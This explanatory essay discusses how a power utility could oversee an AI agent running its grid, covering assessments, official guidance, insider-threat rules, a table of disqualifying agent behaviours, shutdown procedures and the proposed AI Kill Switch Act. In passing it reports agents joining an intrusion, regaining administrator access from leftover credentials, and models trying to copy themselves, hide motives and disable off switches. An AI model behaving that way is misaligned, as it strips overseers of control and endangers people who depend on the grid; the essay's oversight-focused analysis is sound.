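METR's assessment of four AI companies in early 2026 shows how hard it is to get such terms. The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR considers a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. But they could still withdraw quietly and remove confidential details, and METR mentioned a removal only if it judged the material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Several interesting details that supported METR's main claims were left out of the report without a note.

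METR also tried not to invite safety comparisons between the companies, although a utility choosing a supplier would want them. Because METR assessed how companies used AI internally over one month, its findings don't show whether a particular model is fit for a particular job.

By comparison, applicants for a security clearance don't get it if they abandon the application, and they can't edit the investigator's report. METR can't impose such conditions because the companies take part voluntarily. It is unusually open about these compromises and wants clearer standards for what companies must disclose in future assessments.

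A customer has more leverage because it can refuse to buy. The utility could require the developer to disclose any assessment it had withdrawn from, and the assessor to note every removal. Several utilities could share the cost of an assessor so that its income didn't depend on the developer.

The person who approves the agent also has to understand what they are approving. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) raises this concern about safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Writing a good safety case used to show that its writers understood the system, but AI can now produce a coherent document that nobody understands. The paper adds that customers would benefit from a safety case for the underlying model, which developers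 of the most advanced AI don't currently provide.

Barrett and colleagues propose that decision-makers state why their understanding of a system is sufficient and what they don't understand. Others would then test whether the decision-makers can explain, reason about, predict, challenge and revise the case for the system. The researchers designed such tests for a fictional robot manufacturer but haven't yet given them to anyone. The utility could try a simple version in which the responsible manager writes down what the agent will do before each of a series of simulations. A manager who was often wrong would not be ready to approve the agent.

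### What governments advise and require

Current official advice is against giving the agent control of the grid. In their May 2026 guidance, the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States recommend using AI agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never granting them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. The agencies also observe that AI agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defense, so practice already goes beyond what they advise.

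US insider-threat rules still focus on people. In *Defining Insider Threats*, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) describes an insider in government as "a person with access to protected information." CISA revised its main guide to insider threats on September 9, 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) notes that the revision covers the use of AI to manipulate or deceive employees but not the risk from AI agents themselves. The omission is odd because CISA co-wrote the May guidance, which warns that an attacker can use a compromised agent as an insider threat.

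The defense act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, gave the Pentagon the broader duty of developing a security policy for its AI systems within 180 days, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025). Apollo Research's *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025) argues that this policy and related standards could help the department prepare for insider threats, but that depends on what the department includes in them.

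In June 2026 Representative Jackson of Texas proposed assessing insider threats at the Pentagon's AI contractors and giving those contractors voluntary guidance, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). A utility that wants its insider program to cover its AI agent will have to write that into its own rules.

### Taking the authority back

Before the agent starts work, the utility should decide what would disqualify it. Once the managers have cut staff and come to rely on the agent, they will have strong reasons to explain away a warning. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff let a test continue after an alert, two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. Pistillo and colleagues recommend that the government define disqualifying behaviors for AI models and set procedures for containing a model, revoking its authority and reviewing the case, but they don't list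 the behaviors. A list for the control room might look like this:

| Disqualifying event | Immediate response | Condition for return |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tries to get around an approval or a limit | Remove its control of the switches | An outside review, then full vetting as if it were new |
| It gives a false account of its own actions | Remove its control and stop relying on its summaries | An explanation that tests support |
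| It obeys someone with no authority over it | Remove its control and close the channel they used | Tests with similar attacks |
| Its model, instructions or permissions change without review | Restore the last approved version, or switch to manual control | A review of the change and of who made it |
| The same model causes serious harm elsewhere | Let it only give advice | Tests of the behavior that caused the harm |

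The last event requires a contract under which the supplier tells the utility about such incidents promptly.

Someone on every shift needs the power to stop the agent without asking permission. The shift supervisor is a better choice than a manager whose budget depends on the agent, and the utility should promise not to punish a mistaken stop. Restarting the agent can wait, so it should require two people. The stop has to work at the switch controls, without the agent's cooperation, and it should cancel every password and access key the agent has used. Some of OpenAI's agents regained administrator access with material that earlier agents had left behind.

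Strict rules will produce false alarms. If false alarms stopped the agent for four hours once a month, operators would run the grid by hand for 48 hours a year. This practice might be useful, because people who only watch an agent will gradually lose the ability to do its job.

The utility also has to decide how many operators to keep. If each of the 60 works 1,700 hours a year, between 11 and 12 are on duty at any moment. Keeping two on duty around the clock would take 11 people and preserve the two-person rule, but two operators might not be able to run the whole grid without the agent. The managers can test this by switching the agent off without warning on a mild day, with extra staff standing by, and then trying harder conditions in a simulator. The comparison with the agent's savings should include the cost of the operators they need to keep.

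### The AI Kill Switch Act

The utility's stop procedure would affect only its own agent, but a bill in Congress would let the government shut down a model for everyone who uses it. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI acknowledged its agents' role in the Hugging Face intrusion. According to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

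*AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) describes one trigger, a "loss-of-control scenario" in which a model carries out a risky action that its developer did not intend. According to *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026), the bill would cover systems that took more than $100 million of computing to train. A company that offers such a system to others would be covered only if it earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The article also reports that companies would have 15 days to report an incident, and that fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

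Lieu's office presents the bill as a response to the Hugging Face intrusion, but the bill might not have applied to that incident. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing, and the intrusion began in a test. It also covers only systems that companies offer to others, and most of the agents ran on a model OpenAI never meant to release.

A legal duty to have an off switch also doesn't guarantee that the switch will work. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* notes that models have been caught trying to copy themselves elsewhere, hide their motives and disable the switch. The requirement would still be worthwhile because developers who had to maintain and test a switch would be more likely to find such problems before an emergency.

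At the end of November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, who was due to join the House Democratic leadership in January, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. If Congress doesn't, the bill's sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

Fifteen days is far too long to wait during a blackout, so the bill wouldn't give the utility a faster way to stop its own agent. It would create another reason to keep trained operators, because a federal order could remove the agent over something unrelated to the control room. The Commerce Department has already done something similar under existing law. On June 12, 2026 it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*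 (October 2026). A utility that relied on either model would have needed people to run its grid for 19 days.
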